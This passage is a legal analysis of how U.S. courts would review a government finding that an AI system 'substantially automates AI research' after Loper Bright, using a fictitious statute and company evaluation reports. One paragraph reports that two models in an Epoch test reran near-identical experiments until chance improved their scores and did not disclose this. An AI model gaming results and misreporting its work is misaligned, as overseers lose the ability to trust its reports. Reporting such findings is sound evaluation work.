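# Law or Fact: How Courts Would Review a Government Finding That an AI System Has Crossed a Capability Threshold After Loper Bright

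## What a capability threshold triggers, and what Loper Bright changed

When a U.S. federal court reviews an agency's decision, it decides questions of law itself but defers, within limits, to the agency on questions of fact and policy. Lawyers have argued for most of a century about how to distinguish law from fact. The distinction now matters for artificial intelligence because members of Congress have begun to propose laws that take effect when an AI system gains a particular capability.

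Suppose Congress places obligations on the developer of any system that "substantially automates AI research", so that the law applies once AI does much of the work of building better AI. An agency finds that a company's system meets this threshold, and the company sues. If the court treats the finding as one of fact, the company must show that no reasonable official could have reached it on the evidence. If the court treats it as one of law, the judges decide for themselves what "substantially automates" means, and the agency may lose even if its evidence was sound and its reading sensible.

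The risk of losing that way grew in June 2024, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended forty years of deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, written into a law or policy, that triggers a duty, a restriction or a power when a system reaches it. A threshold determination is an official decision about whether a particular system has reached that level.

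The consequences of a determination vary widely. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies developing certain powerful models to report to the government. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. A company may decide that complying with a reporting duty costs less than a lawsuit, but it will almost certainly go to court over a ban on its main product.

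The usual alternative is a compute threshold, which counts the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The figure that recurs in American proposals is 10^26 operations. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total at about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

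operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the threshold. A judge reviewing that determination would mostly check the multiplication. Some legal questions remain, such as whether later fine-tuning counts towards the total, but a drafter can settle them in a sentence. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, does so by counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications along with the original training run in its definition of a frontier model.

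*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the advantages for legislators of using compute as a threshold. Regulators can measure and verify it, and developers can estimate it before training begins, so they know early whether the law will cover them. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers can build very capable models with less compute, and a fixed threshold starts to exclude them.

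Drafters have tried to fix this by adding capability tests. In May 2024 the California Senate passed a version of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. After industry objected, the drafters replaced the second test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. The European Union's AI Act places duties on models with "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that figure.

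Executive Order 14110 had both kinds of test. Its main definition depended on high performance at dangerous tasks, with examples such as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts who want to make biological or chemical weapons. Until the Commerce Department wrote something more detailed, a compute number applied instead. Like "substantially automates AI research", the main definition puts a word of degree in front of an activity. According to *Legal Considerations*, a legislator who writes a threshold in such general terms leaves evaluation "to the discretion of future interpreters". The paper does not specify who those interpreters are, but since *Loper Bright* many of them will be judges.

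Automated AI research is especially hard to write into law because there is no agreed way to test for it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, in its comments on a proposed federal framework for frontier AI. The framework would have a federal testing centre develop evaluation methods later, together with the companies being tested. An agency applying such a law would have to choose a method, defend it and decide how much automation is enough, and a developer could challenge each of these steps in court.

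### Section 706 and the standards of review

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the default rules for court review of federal agency action. Congress can replace these defaults in a particular statute with a review clause, which specifies which court reviews a decision and how strictly. Otherwise, courts apply section 706 of the APA, *Scope of review* (2011), which requires them to "decide all relevant questions of law" and to interpret statutes and the Constitution. They must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not ...", that exceeds the agency's statutory authority, or that skips a required procedure. In formal proceedings, where the agency holds a hearing and decides on the record of that hearing, courts must also set aside action that is "unsupported by substantial evidence".

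Courts have drawn three standards of review from this text:

- In de novo review the court answers the question itself and owes no deference to the agency's answer. Example: whether "AI research" in a statute includes the design of computer chips.
- In substantial-evidence review the court upholds a finding if a reasonable person could have reached it on the record, even if the judges would have found otherwise. Example: whether a system ran a set of experiments without human help, when two qualified experts disagree.
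- In arbitrary-and-capricious review the court asks whether the agency considered the relevant matters and explained its choice rationally. Example: the agency's decision to rely on one set of tests and give little weight to another.

Outside formal proceedings, arbitrary-and-capricious review covers the agency's fact-finding as well as its policy choices.

Section 706 does not define a "question of law". Bernard Schwartz, an administrative law professor, pointed this out in 1950, in an article that the *Loper Bright* majority quotes with approval. He wrote that the section leaves courts "the task of determining in each case what are questions of law". That task is most of the difficulty with a capability threshold. Everyone accepts that courts decide law and agencies find facts, but the parties will dispute whether "this system substantially automates AI research" is a matter of law or fact.

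### Why the label mattered less under Chevron

For forty years an agency could often win whether the question was labeled law or fact, because of *Chevron U.S.A. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision about air pollution. The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency allowed states to treat all the polluting equipment in one industrial grouping as a single source, and an environmental group objected. The Court upheld the agency, and its method became the standard way to resolve disputes over what a regulatory statute means.

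The method had two steps. At step one, the court used the ordinary tools of interpretation to decide whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the court applied what Congress had enacted. If the statute was silent or ambiguous on the question, the court asked at step two only whether the agency's reading was permissible, and upheld a permissible reading even if the judges would have read the statute differently.

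The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) identifies the assumptions behind *Chevron* deference. Courts assumed that Congress meant agencies to resolve the ambiguities it left in statutes, that agencies knew more than judges about the statutes they administered, and that agencies had the better claim to make policy because they answer to elected officials.

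In the AI case, the agency reads "substantially automates" to mean that the system does a large part of the research work, while the developer reads it to mean nearly all of it. Under *Chevron*, a court that treated this as a question of law would probably have found "substantially" ambiguous, judged "a large part" a permissible reading, and upheld the agency. A court that treated it as a question of fact would have asked whether reasonable evidence supported the finding and would probably also have upheld the agency, so the developer had little to gain from disputing which kind of question it was.

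This deference had exceptions, and some might have applied to an AI statute. *Chevron* generally applied only where Congress had given the agency power to make rules with the force of law and the agency had used that power. Courts also withheld deference on questions of deep "economic and political significance", and a power to halt work on a leading company's best model could well have raised such a question. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, but the lower courts kept applying it until *Loper Bright* overruled it. The Congressional Research Service expected the change to have most of its effect in the lower courts, because they decide nearly all challenges to agency action.

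### What Loper Bright decided

*Loper Bright* concerned a National Marine Fisheries Service rule that required some Atlantic herring boats to carry observers and to pay for them when the government did not. The agency estimated that this would cost up to $710 a day and could cut a vessel owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent. The fisheries statute provided for industry-paid observers in certain other fisheries but had no similar terms for Atlantic herring. Two federal appeals courts applied *Chevron* and upheld the rule. The Supreme Court took the cases only to decide whether *Chevron* should stand, and six justices voted to overrule it.

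In Loper Bright, the Court held that the APA requires courts to exercise independent judgment in deciding whether an agency has acted within its statutory authority, and that they may not defer to an agency's interpretation of the law "simply because a statute is ambiguous". Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that every statute has a single best meaning, which a court finds with the same tools whether or not an agency is a party. A court therefore may not accept an agency's reading that is reasonable but not the best.

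Roberts based that conclusion largely on a contrast within section 706, where Congress set deferential standards for reviewing fact-finding and policymaking but none for questions of law. Justice Kagan pointed out in dissent that the section never prescribes de novo review of legal questions either. Roberts conceded this but answered that courts had decided such questions independently since the founding, so Congress did not need to state the standard.

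An AI agency would defend its readings of a statute by appeal to its expertise, an argument the Court addressed in Loper Bright. The government had argued that Congress must want agencies to resolve ambiguities in fields they understand better than judges do. Roberts replied that even when an ambiguity touches a technical matter, that does not mean Congress took the power to interpret away from the courts. He added that judges regularly handle technical statutes, with help from the parties, outside experts and the agency itself. Kagan argued in dissent that Congress's instructions sometimes do not settle a question, and that a court that insists on finding a best meaning anyway is filling a gap Congress left to someone else. The majority's position is easier to accept for a phrase like "stationary source" than for a word of degree like "substantially". It is hard to see what interpretive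 tool would show that "substantially" means 50 percent of research tasks and not 60.

After *Loper Bright*, a court may still give weight to an agency's reading of a statute if it finds the reading persuasive, but it is not bound by that reading. Lawyers call this *Skidmore* respect, after *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). The weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how sound its reasoning is and whether its position has stayed the same over time. An interpretation may be especially useful if it dates from about the time of enactment and has not changed since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. For example, an agency might issue guidance a month after the law passes, explaining why "AI research" excludes routine bug fixing. If the agency had followed that guidance ever since, it would have a good claim to respect, unlike a definition that first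 appeared in the agency's brief against one developer.

*Loper Bright* did not change the deference courts give to agencies' fact-finding and policymaking. A court still asks only whether there is adequate support for a finding that a system completed certain experiments unaided, and whether the agency was rational in choosing one defensible testing method over another.

The decision also allows Congress to let the agency set the threshold. Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that it gives an agency discretion, for instance when Congress directs it to define a term. The court then decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Courts no longer presume that ambiguity alone grants this discretion. A developer will therefore argue that Congress set the threshold itself and left judges to interpret it, and the agency will look for statutory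 language that delegates the decision to it.

How much this hurts agencies in practice is uncertain. Six months after the decision, the Congressional Research Service reported some evidence from the lower courts suggesting that agencies will lose more often where the meaning of a statute is in dispute. But judges who find an agency's view sensible may still uphold it by relying more heavily on *Skidmore*, or by finding more readily that Congress delegated the question to the agency.

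### The question the Court left open

Even if the parties agree on what the system did and a court has settled what "automates" means, someone must still decide whether that much automation is "substantial". Whether established facts satisfy a legal standard is what lawyers call a mixed question, and *Loper Bright* contains no rule for such questions.

The *Loper Bright* majority came closest to addressing this kind of finding when it discussed two 1940s cases, *Gray v. Powell* and *NLRB v. Hearst*, in which the Court had deferred to agencies that applied a broad statutory term to particular facts. Chief Justice Roberts called those determinations "factbound" and explained that the Court had thought deference appropriate where applying the term was "sufficiently intertwined with the agency's factfinding". He added that the Court had been far from consistent about this even then. He neither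 overruled the two cases nor told lower courts to follow them.

Both sides in an AI case could quote Loper Bright. The government would argue that judging how much research a system automates is about as factbound as a determination can be. The developer would stress the words "as applied" in an older statement that Roberts also quoted, which says that interpreting statutes "as applied to justiciable controversies" belongs exclusively to judges.

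In March 2026, the Supreme Court answered the question for one statute. *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* concerned how courts should review a finding that the harm an asylum seeker suffered did not amount to "persecution". The appeals courts had split, with six deciding the point de novo and five deferring, according to *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens’ Access* (Valdez, 2026). The justices unanimously chose substantial-evidence review for the whole determination, including the application of the legal standard to the facts. That helps an agency that wants deference on "substantially automates", though perhaps not by much. *Building A Persecution Case After Justices' Asylum Ruling* (Lai, Farzaneh and Farzaneh, 2026) describes the decision as concerning determinations under a provision of the immigration laws, and an AI statute might have no comparable review clause.

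### The law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute appears to impose a duty or restriction, or grant a power, based on the automation of AI research. Federal testing of new models largely depends on developers' agreement. Roll Call reported in June that President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models. Because developers can decline these reviews, they have little to challenge in court.

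One of several related proposals in Congress is the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), which Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced in the House in August 2026. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, track how well AI systems can conduct AI research on their own. Developers that sign federal testing agreements would have to disclose, on request, how much they had used AI to build their models, including estimates of the work done without human review. The bill sets no level of automation at which a developer must stop or change anything. Its more basic purpose is to gather information. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, says the government has no reliable way to track how fast these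 abilities are growing inside the companies.

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would impose much heavier consequences. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the act would ban models that recursively improve themselves until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. An agency enforcing that ban would have to decide which models "recursively self-improve", and a developer whose model was found to do so would have good reason to contest both the agency's reading of the phrase and its evidence. The Sanders–Casar ban on systems able to modify their own functions would invite similar suits.

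The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan bill that LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It starts from the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, and its definitions contain no test for automated research, but it would still leave officials some decisions that require judgment rather than calculation. According to BillTrack50's summary, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict frontier models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk depends on whether a model could "materially contribute" to mass casualties or to more than a billion dollars in damage, for example by evading its developer's control. A company that received such an order could dispute the word "materially" much as another might dispute "substantially".

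## Splitting the finding into its separate questions

An agency must answer at least five questions before it can find that "System X substantially automates AI research." Some of them concern what happened in a laboratory and others what Congress enacted. A developer will challenge in court the answer that gets the least deference, and the agency will try to present that same answer as a finding of fact.

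### The running example

The statute, the system and the figures in this example are fictitious. Suppose Congress forbids a developer to use any system that "substantially automates AI research" to build a successor until a federal agency has approved a safety plan. The statute defines none of the quoted words. One laboratory's researchers use a model, system X, every day. The agency examines the laboratory's code records and staff time logs and finds two things:

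- System X writes 80% of the laboratory's code.
- Coding took 25% of research hours before the staff had system X. The other 75% went on reading, choosing and designing experiments, interpreting results and writing them up.

Out of every 1,000 research hours, then, coding used to take 250. If a line that system X writes would have taken a person as long as any other line, the system has taken over 80% of those 250 hours. That makes 200 hours, or 20% of all research time:

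0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

This also limits how much faster the research can go. Suppose the 200 hours fall to zero. The staff still need 800 hours to do what used to take 1,000, so the pace rises to at most

1 / (1 − 0.20) = 1.25

times the old one. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took. Even if system X wrote all the code, the limit would be 1 / (1 − 0.25), or about 1.33. To double the pace it would have to take over half of all research hours. The real gain is probably below the limit, because people must check the code. If checking takes 50 of the 200 hours, the figure drops to 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18.

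The limit holds only if researchers keep doing the same mix of work as before. When code takes almost no effort to write, they may run experiments they would once have skipped, and a few of those may save them weeks of thinking. Readers debated this under a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. One reader described testing more ideas than before and finding good ones about as often. Economists could reasonably disagree about how far easily written code can replace other research work, so an expert for the agency might defend a figure somewhat above 1.25.

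The same facts therefore give three answers to the question of how much system X automates:

- 80%, if the statute is about the share of code
- 20%, if it is about the share of research hours
- at most 1.25 times the old pace, if it is about speed

Which measure to use is a legal question, because it depends on what "automates AI research" means in the statute. The figures are factual. The parties will disagree about who decides whether 20% is "substantial", because that question is partly legal and partly factual.

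The choice of measure alone could decide the case. Few judges would call 80% insubstantial, so if the court accepts the measure that produces that figure, the developer will have little basis for disputing "substantially". At 20%, both sides have a reasonable argument. If the measure is a speedup of 1.25 times, the developer can also argue that Congress did not have a 25% increase in mind when it restricted the building of new models.

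### Five questions, from fact to law

The table puts the questions in order, with historical fact at the top and pure law at the bottom.

| Question | In the running example | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agency measure? | System X writes 80% of the code, and coding took 25% of research hours | Historical fact |
| What do the measurements imply about real research work? | System X has taken over 20% of research hours | Expert inference from facts |
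| Do the facts meet the statutory standard? | Whether 20% is "substantial" | Mixed question |
| What do "automates" and "substantially" mean? | Whether to count code, hours or speed, and what degree the statute requires | Law, though "substantially" leans towards the middle |
| What does "AI research" cover? | Whether writing code is research at all | Law |

The step from measurement to real work is easy to miss because the agency can make it in one line of multiplication. Suppose the developer's expert testifies that system X writes the easy 80% of the code, which used to take people only half of their coding time. On that account, the system has taken over 12.5% of research hours, and the limit on the speedup falls to about 1.14 times. The two sides then disagree about what to infer from the code records, though not about the records themselves or the statute. On that kind of question,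 courts usually defer to an agency that has explained its reasoning.

The definition of "AI research" sets the denominator of the percentage. If the phrase covers only choosing, designing and interpreting experiments, system X does none of it. If it covers everything a laboratory does to improve its models, it clearly includes coding and perhaps also buying chips and cleaning data. Epoch AI, a research group, has drafted a list of more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. An agency could borrow such a list, but it would still have to decide how to weight the tasks. A system that fully automates 12 out of 60 tasks automates 20% of them by count, but those 12 might take up 5% of a laboratory's hours or 50%.

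A policy report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes a simpler division that forecasters usually make. They separate software engineering, which includes writing the code for experiments, from "research taste", the judgment about which experiments are worth running. System X does much of the engineering and, on the agency's evidence, exercises no research taste. A developer could argue that research taste is what makes the work research.

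The word "automates" leaves unclear how much a person may still do. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, AI generates three quarters of Google's new code and human developers then review it. Google has automated that coding if the word only requires a machine to do the labor, but not if it also excludes work where a person must approve each result.

The line between law and application depends on how precisely the court defines "substantially". If the court held that the word means at least half of research hours, only arithmetic would remain, and the agency would lose at 20%. If it held that the word means "to a considerable degree", someone would still have to judge whether 20% is considerable. A vague definition therefore leaves most of the decision to the mixed question, and lawyers disagree about how to classify that question.

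These questions also affect one another, because an agency has to have some meaning in mind before it knows what to measure. If the agency collects only code records and the court later decides that the statute is about speed, the agency will have no findings on speed and will probably have to start again. A cautious agency would make findings on all three measures and explain why each supports its conclusion, if each does.

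### How far apart the measures are in practice

Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on how AI was affecting its own research shows the same spread at a real laboratory. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score, that of Gemini 4 Argon, to extra computing power and organizational investment.

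An agency could say that AI does most of the coding at that laboratory, that it finishes about 12% of code changes without human help, or that it has not noticeably changed the pace. Each is a fair account of the same report, but they would lead to different outcomes under a statute that did not specify a measure.

Seven weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An agency's lawyers would quote that remark early in their brief. The company could answer that the article describes AI assisting scientists, which is not automation, and that the remark, unlike the October report, included no figures.

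Anthropic's share of AI-written code is close to the one in the running example. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that AI writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its codebase. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe it was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By the arithmetic above, a laboratory with that share of AI-written code could be anywhere from barely faster to twice as fast, depending on how much of its time coding used to take and what else the AI now does.

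Code share and speed both measure a laboratory's ongoing work. A tester can instead give a system a research problem and see what it produces. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of specialized chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

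GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for that. Fable 5's method did not usefully improve performance; its gain was 2%, according to Owen's full report of the same title (2026). Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up. An agency that relied on a system's own account of its research would have the same problem.

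The gap between 35% and 15% comes from whether the tester allows for training time when comparing techniques, and either method is reasonable. Neither figure is the share of AI research that the model can do. The test covered one invention and two models. Newer models did better, although they had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique, but still did not match it.

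Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), separated engineering from research more directly. They gave AI agents the central questions of two good papers that were not yet published, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both pieces of research were rejected, so the share of work automated was 100% measured by engineering tasks and zero measured by acceptable research results. Two cases are very few, and researchers may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly, but the design tests the part of research that code share leaves out.

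Other evidence shows AI systems doing better. IFP describes an open-ended project on an unsolved problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. The models in that project had a score to improve, whereas in the July study authors had to judge whether an answer was good research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most benchmarks use narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify. An agency that tests only such tasks will tend to find more automation than one that asks experts to grade whole projects.

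Stronger models have not closed this gap entirely. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the relevant abilities are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. An agency's figures may therefore describe an obsolete system by the time a court hears the case.

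### From benchmark scores to the pace of research

METR has made the most detailed attempt to measure speed. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that many steps lie between a measurement and a conclusion about automated research.

METR compared the growth of an index combining Anthropic's models' scores on many benchmarks since October 2025 with its growth over the previous year and a half. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The interval covers only statistical uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that the estimate ranged from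 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the analysis, and that including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4.

Faster progress could have causes other than AI. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to less well-defined work. METR also noted that much of the underlying evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic withheld from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative.

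Informed observers had started with different expectations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model put it at 1.5 or more. An agency could probably have found a qualified expert to support any figure from 1.2 to 2.

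Staff surveys raise a similar problem. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how employees used the company's models. METR accepted that the employees had given those answers but argued that the answers were little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the sample, the wording of the questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such surveys badly. In the table's terms, the answers are historical fact, and METR disputed the inference drawn from them.

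### How the companies word their own thresholds

Developers already set thresholds for automated AI research in their own safety policies. These policies do not bind courts, but a legislator looking for statutory language would probably start with them.

Anthropic's current policy, which took effect in July 2026, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases its two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that AI automating the work caused the speedup, rather than more compute or other inputs.

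The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels. A model reached the lower level if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. The higher level was full automation. One sign of it was models improving by a generation in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

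The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treated acceleration and automation as separate thresholds. A model reached the acceleration threshold if its use led to AI progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. It reached the automation threshold if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. The forecasting firm FutureSearch notes that the published documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both thresholds as not reached.

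Sorting the words shows how much judgment each policy leaves over.

| Policy | Words an evaluator can measure | Words that call for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the rate; the fastest sustained earlier rate | "Overall" progress; AI contributing "much"; "plausibly" due to AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A fifth of the 2024 time; several months | "Highly performant"; "mid-career"; a "generational" improvement |
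| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Comparable cost | "Substantially" accelerating; "fully" automating a team's work |

The sorting is rough. "Twice the rate" can be measured only after someone has chosen an index of progress and a starting date. "Fully" is an ordinary word of degree, but it leaves less room for argument than "substantially" because a single task that still needs a person is evidence against it. Google DeepMind's first threshold has the same difficulty as the invented statute, since a court could not tell from the words alone whether a speed-up of 1.25 was enough.

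Anthropic's number avoids that difficulty, but it did not prevent a dispute over whether the company had crossed its own threshold. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

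If a statute had used the same number, the judges would have had little to decide about the legal meaning of "twice". The parties would have argued over the 1.97 figure and the choices that produced it, and courts usually defer to an agency on those. A numerical threshold therefore moves the argument from law towards fact, which helps the agency if its evidence is good.

The company then gave two answers within two days. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic concluded in its November 9 documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, Anthropic told securities regulators that the company had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that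 both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

The invented statute restricts a "system", so its agency could not rely on the second kind of statement alone. A laboratory's pace depends on every model its staff use, and on its people and chips. If the agency measures speed, it must also show how much of the gain comes from system X. In that case it must also decide whether "automates", in the present tense, covers what the next model will probably do.

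## Identifying who makes the first decision and whose review rules apply

A court can defer to an official only if the official has decided something. Many statutes do not require an agency to find that a system has crossed a threshold, so a developer's lawyer should start by identifying who applies the definition first. The statute's verbs usually make this clear. "The Secretary shall determine" gives the decision to an agency. "A person who violates this section is liable for a civil penalty" usually leaves it to a court, and "whoever knowingly violates" leaves it to a jury.

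The developer often has to apply the definition before any official does, because it needs to know whether the law covers its system. A court owes no deference to the developer's answer.

### Federal agency findings

Suppose the agency in the running example determines that system X's 20% share of research hours is substantial, and the developer sues under the APA. The court normally considers only the record the agency compiled and hears no new witnesses. If the developer wants the court to consider its expert's lower figure of 12.5%, it has to submit that evidence to the agency first.

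Review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is available only if the decision-maker is an agency. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the APA. If Congress gave the determination to the President personally, a developer could still argue that the President had exceeded the statute or the Constitution, but it could not ask a court to apply the standards in section 706 of the APA.

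### Civil penalty suits

Suppose instead that the statute lets the agency sue for a penalty but not make a determination itself. The same staff analysis is then one party's evidence. The government has to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, and the developer can call its own expert and cross-examine the government's.

That difference can change the result. Suppose a court has held that "substantially" requires at least 15% of research hours. The agency's estimate of 20% meets that minimum, but the developer's estimate of 12.5% does not. Under APA review, judges who find 12.5% somewhat more likely must still uphold the agency if a reasonable person could accept 20%. In a penalty suit, a fact-finder with the same view of the evidence must rule for the developer.

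In federal court the fact-finder is often a jury. *Tull v. United States* (1987), a water pollution case, held that a defendant facing civil penalties has a right to a jury on liability, although the judge sets the amount. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not avoid juries by imposing fraud penalties in its own hearings. The Court relied on the similarity between securities fraud and common-law fraud, so the ruling may not extend to a new duty about AI research.

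In enforcement cases, trial courts generally interpret the statute for themselves, with appropriate respect for the agency's view. The Supreme Court held this in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute over unwanted faxes, when it reversed a lower court that had treated itself as bound by a federal agency's reading of the statute.

A developer may also go through both routes in turn, if it ignores an agency's determination and the agency sues to enforce it. Section 703 of the APA lets the developer contest the determination in that suit, unless Congress gave it an earlier, adequate and exclusive opportunity for judicial review.

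### Criminal prosecutions

If Congress makes it a crime to use a covered system without approval, courts will give no deference to the government's reading of the statute. The leading case is *Abramski v. United States* (2014). Bruce Abramski bought a pistol for his uncle but stated on a federal form that he was the actual buyer. The federal firearms bureau had once treated such purchases as lawful if the true buyer could legally own a gun, but it later changed its position. Abramski relied on the earlier view. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that neither view mattered, because "criminal laws are for courts, not for the Government, to construe".

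Abramski still lost, 5–4, because the majority read the statute to cover his purchase. The dissenters would have applied the rule of lenity, under which a court resolves ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The majority thought the text, context and purpose left too little doubt for that. A developer would have a better claim to lenity over whether "AI research" includes routine coding than Abramski had over who counts as the buyer of a gun. But it would still have to show that serious doubt remained after the court had used every other tool of interpretation.

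"Substantially" is harder to attack in this way because criminal laws often use words of degree. When the Court struck down a different provision as too vague in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

The jury would probably decide whether 20% is enough. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Court held that jurors must decide whether a false statement was "material", even though that is a mixed question of law and fact, because materiality was an element of the crime. By the same reasoning, the judge would explain what "substantially" means and the jurors would apply it to system X. The prosecution would have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, so the jury might acquit if an expert made the 12.5% figure credible.

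Criminal penalties can also affect civil cases. A statute has the same meaning in criminal and civil cases, and the Court said in *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004) that the rule of lenity applies to a law with both uses. An agency that asks Congress for criminal penalties may therefore make its interpretation of the statute harder to defend in civil cases.

### Voluntary commitments

A company may promise to pause when its model reaches a certain capability, or agree to let a federal laboratory test the model. If the testers report that system X substantially automates AI research, a court may have nothing to review. The APA generally allows suits only over final agency action, and under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A test report that triggers no duty has no legal consequences, even if it embarrasses the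 company.

This changes if another official relies on the report, for instance to refuse a license, or if another law makes the promise enforceable, as California has done for some of these promises.

### SB 53 in California

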